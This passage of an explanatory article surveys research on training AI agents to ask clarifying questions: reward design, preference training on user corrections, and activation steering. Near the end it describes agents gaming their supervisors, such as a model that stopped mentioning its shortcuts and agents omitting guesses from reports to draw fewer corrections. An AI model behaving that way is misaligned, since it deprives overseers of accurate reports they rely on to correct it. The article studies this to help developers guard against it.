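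When the agents could decide whether to ask, they asked late or not at all. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, and its first question came 43% of the way through on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Gulati and colleagues call GPT-5.2 an "over-clarifier", which seems unfair because all of these requests were incomplete. They didn't measure how often it asks when a request is complete.

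An agent should therefore check the goal early but stay ready to ask about gaps it discovers later. A late question can still be very valuable just before an irreversible action, because the agent can still avoid any loss the action might cause.

### Rewarding good questions

Outcome rewards alone can teach an agent to guess. Trinh and colleagues changed the reward for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, adding 0.3 for each question that targeted a gap and subtracting 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated question. At the end, the model also received a reward equal to the share of gaps it had found.

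The trained model asked better questions and solved more tasks, including in the domain it hadn't trained on. A model trained only on database tasks also got better at asking questions about software tasks, which suggests it learned something general about missing information.

But this reward strongly favors asking. Even without the final reward, a question earns a positive reward on average if it has more than a 25% chance of targeting a gap. Every training task also contained several gaps, so the model never practiced on requests that needed no questions.

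*When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) includes both kinds of request. In their tests, prompted models either asked about every query or asked questions too vague to recover the missing information. Their training method rewards a question according to how much the user's reply raises the probability that a separate, fixed model gives to the correct answer, and adds a reward or penalty that depends on whether the query was ambiguous. The resulting 7-billion-parameter model beat the strongest earlier method on three benchmarks, but these test question answering, where a wrong guess doesn't cause data loss.

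### Turning corrections into training data

Both methods need tasks in which the researchers already know what is missing. Users' corrections during ordinary use provide another kind of data. For example, an agent might ask which draft to ship, and the user might reply that there is only one. Developers can use this correction in several ways.

They can replay it as a demonstration during fine-tuning, which makes the corrected action, shipping the draft, more likely. This shows the model what to do but not what was wrong with the question.

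They can also treat the correction as a preference between two steps. If x is the context, y⁺ the corrected step and y⁻ the original one, a method called direct preference optimization reduces

loss = −log σ( β [ log(π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)) − log(π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x)) ] )

where π₀ is the model before training, σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly training holds the model near π₀. The loss falls as the corrected step becomes more likely relative to the original. Dong and colleagues cite several studies that used variants of this method to encourage models to ask for clarification.

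Zavattari and colleagues instead use corrections as labels that mark where the model's computation went wrong. Their agent reads a one-line request and a list of three items, then either acts or asks. Each request appears twice with identical wording, once with items that make it clear and once with items that make it ambiguous.

The supervisor is a fixed rule that is given the item the user means, so it can mark every needless question and supply the right action. Two people, including the paper's first author, checked its decisions. The independent annotator's agreement with the rule on 60 episodes was 0.90, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

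The researchers used the labels to train a probe that predicts from a model's activations whether the model is about to ask. They then changed the activations along the direction the probe had found. This turned 72–100% of needless questions into actions, depending on the model, while random changes almost never did. These high rates required a large change. A smaller one worked on only 12–20% of the questions in four of the models, but on 75% in Phi-4.

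In those four models, the activations correctly represented the request as clear, but the models asked anyway. Better detection of ambiguity wouldn't help these models. Phi-4 seemed more uncertain when it asked.

A system built for one model, Qwen2.5-3B, changed the model's activations only when the request looked clear and the model was about to ask a question. Over three runs of 200 episodes each, failures fell from 91, 86 and 95 to 24, 17 and 16, and the model still asked nearly all of its legitimate questions. Telling the model in the prompt not to ask unnecessary questions made the supervisor step in slightly more often.

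Zavattari and colleagues also tried to make the change permanent by fine-tuning on the corrections. Ordinary imitation, which could change every layer, met all their criteria in nine of ten runs on the four models other than Qwen. On Qwen it failed all three times, because the model also stopped asking 11 to 14 of about 100 legitimate questions. Fine-tuning only the layers that the probe had identified worked on Qwen but failed on most of the others. The corrections were meant to teach the models not to ask about clear requests, but gemma-2-2b learned never to ask, even about ambiguous ones.

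Some repeated mistakes can be fixed without training. In an early version of the experiment, agents asked a legitimate question, received the answer and then asked it again in 45–67% of episodes. The harness had left the agent's own question out of its context. Once the researchers put it back, the repetition stopped in both models they retested.

### Learning only from what people notice

People miss many mistakes, as Anthropic's paid testers did with dangerous commands, whereas the rule in this experiment catches every needless question. If developers treat every uncorrected step as a good example, the missed mistakes end up in the training data. Zavattari and colleagues trained on the model's own replies wherever the supervisor hadn't stepped in, which is safe only if the supervisor catches every mistake.

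The missed mistakes also bias the corrections toward asking less. A user always notices a needless question because they have to answer it, but a wrong guess may look like a correct result. Suppose an agent asks 100 needless questions and makes 100 wrong guesses, and the user corrects all of the questions but only 30 of the guesses. The log then contains 100 corrections toward asking less and 30 toward asking more, although the guesses may have done far more damage.

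An agent can also learn to satisfy the supervisor without serving the user better. The rule in Zavattari and colleagues' study accepted any question about an ambiguous request, but the annotators found that some of these questions offered the user an option that didn't fit. Training with that rule wouldn't discourage such questions. With human supervisors, an agent might receive fewer corrections if it left its guesses out of its reports, much as the model in Google's accidental training run stopped mentioning many of its shortcuts.

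Developers can reduce both problems by checking a random sample of uncorrected steps against what the user wanted. They can also test the trained agent on both clear and ambiguous requests, since gemma-2-2b would have looked completely successful if it had been tested only on clear ones.
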